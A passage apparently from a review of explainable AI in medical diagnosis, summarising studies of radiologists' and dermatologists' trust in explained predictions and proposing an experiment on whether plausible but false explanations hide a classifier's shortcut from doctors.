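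An experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms was excluded from the main analysis because people had written the explanations. In that experiment, adding numerical attributes to heatmaps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice.

Dermatology has some larger studies. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms increased trust and confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an explained prediction than with a prediction alone. Eye tracking showed signs of greater mental effort when the dermatologists disagreed with the system. They may have examined those cases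 more carefully, but this doesn't show that they could recognise a wrong explanation.

An eye specialist can tell from the image when the system reports exudates that aren't there. If the exudates are there but the system based its diagnosis on the camera border, the specialist can't tell that from the image. The safety studies in the review examined whether doctors accept wrong predictions, so they didn't cover correct predictions with wrong explanations.

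Researchers could test whether doctors trust a classifier more when its explanation is plausible but false by training one to use a known shortcut. Doctors would see correct diagnoses, half explained by the shortcut and half by a visible clinical sign that the classifier didn't use, and rate how far they would rely on the system for the next patient. If they relied on it more when shown the clinical sign, the explanations would be hiding the classifier's fault instead of helping doctors notice it.
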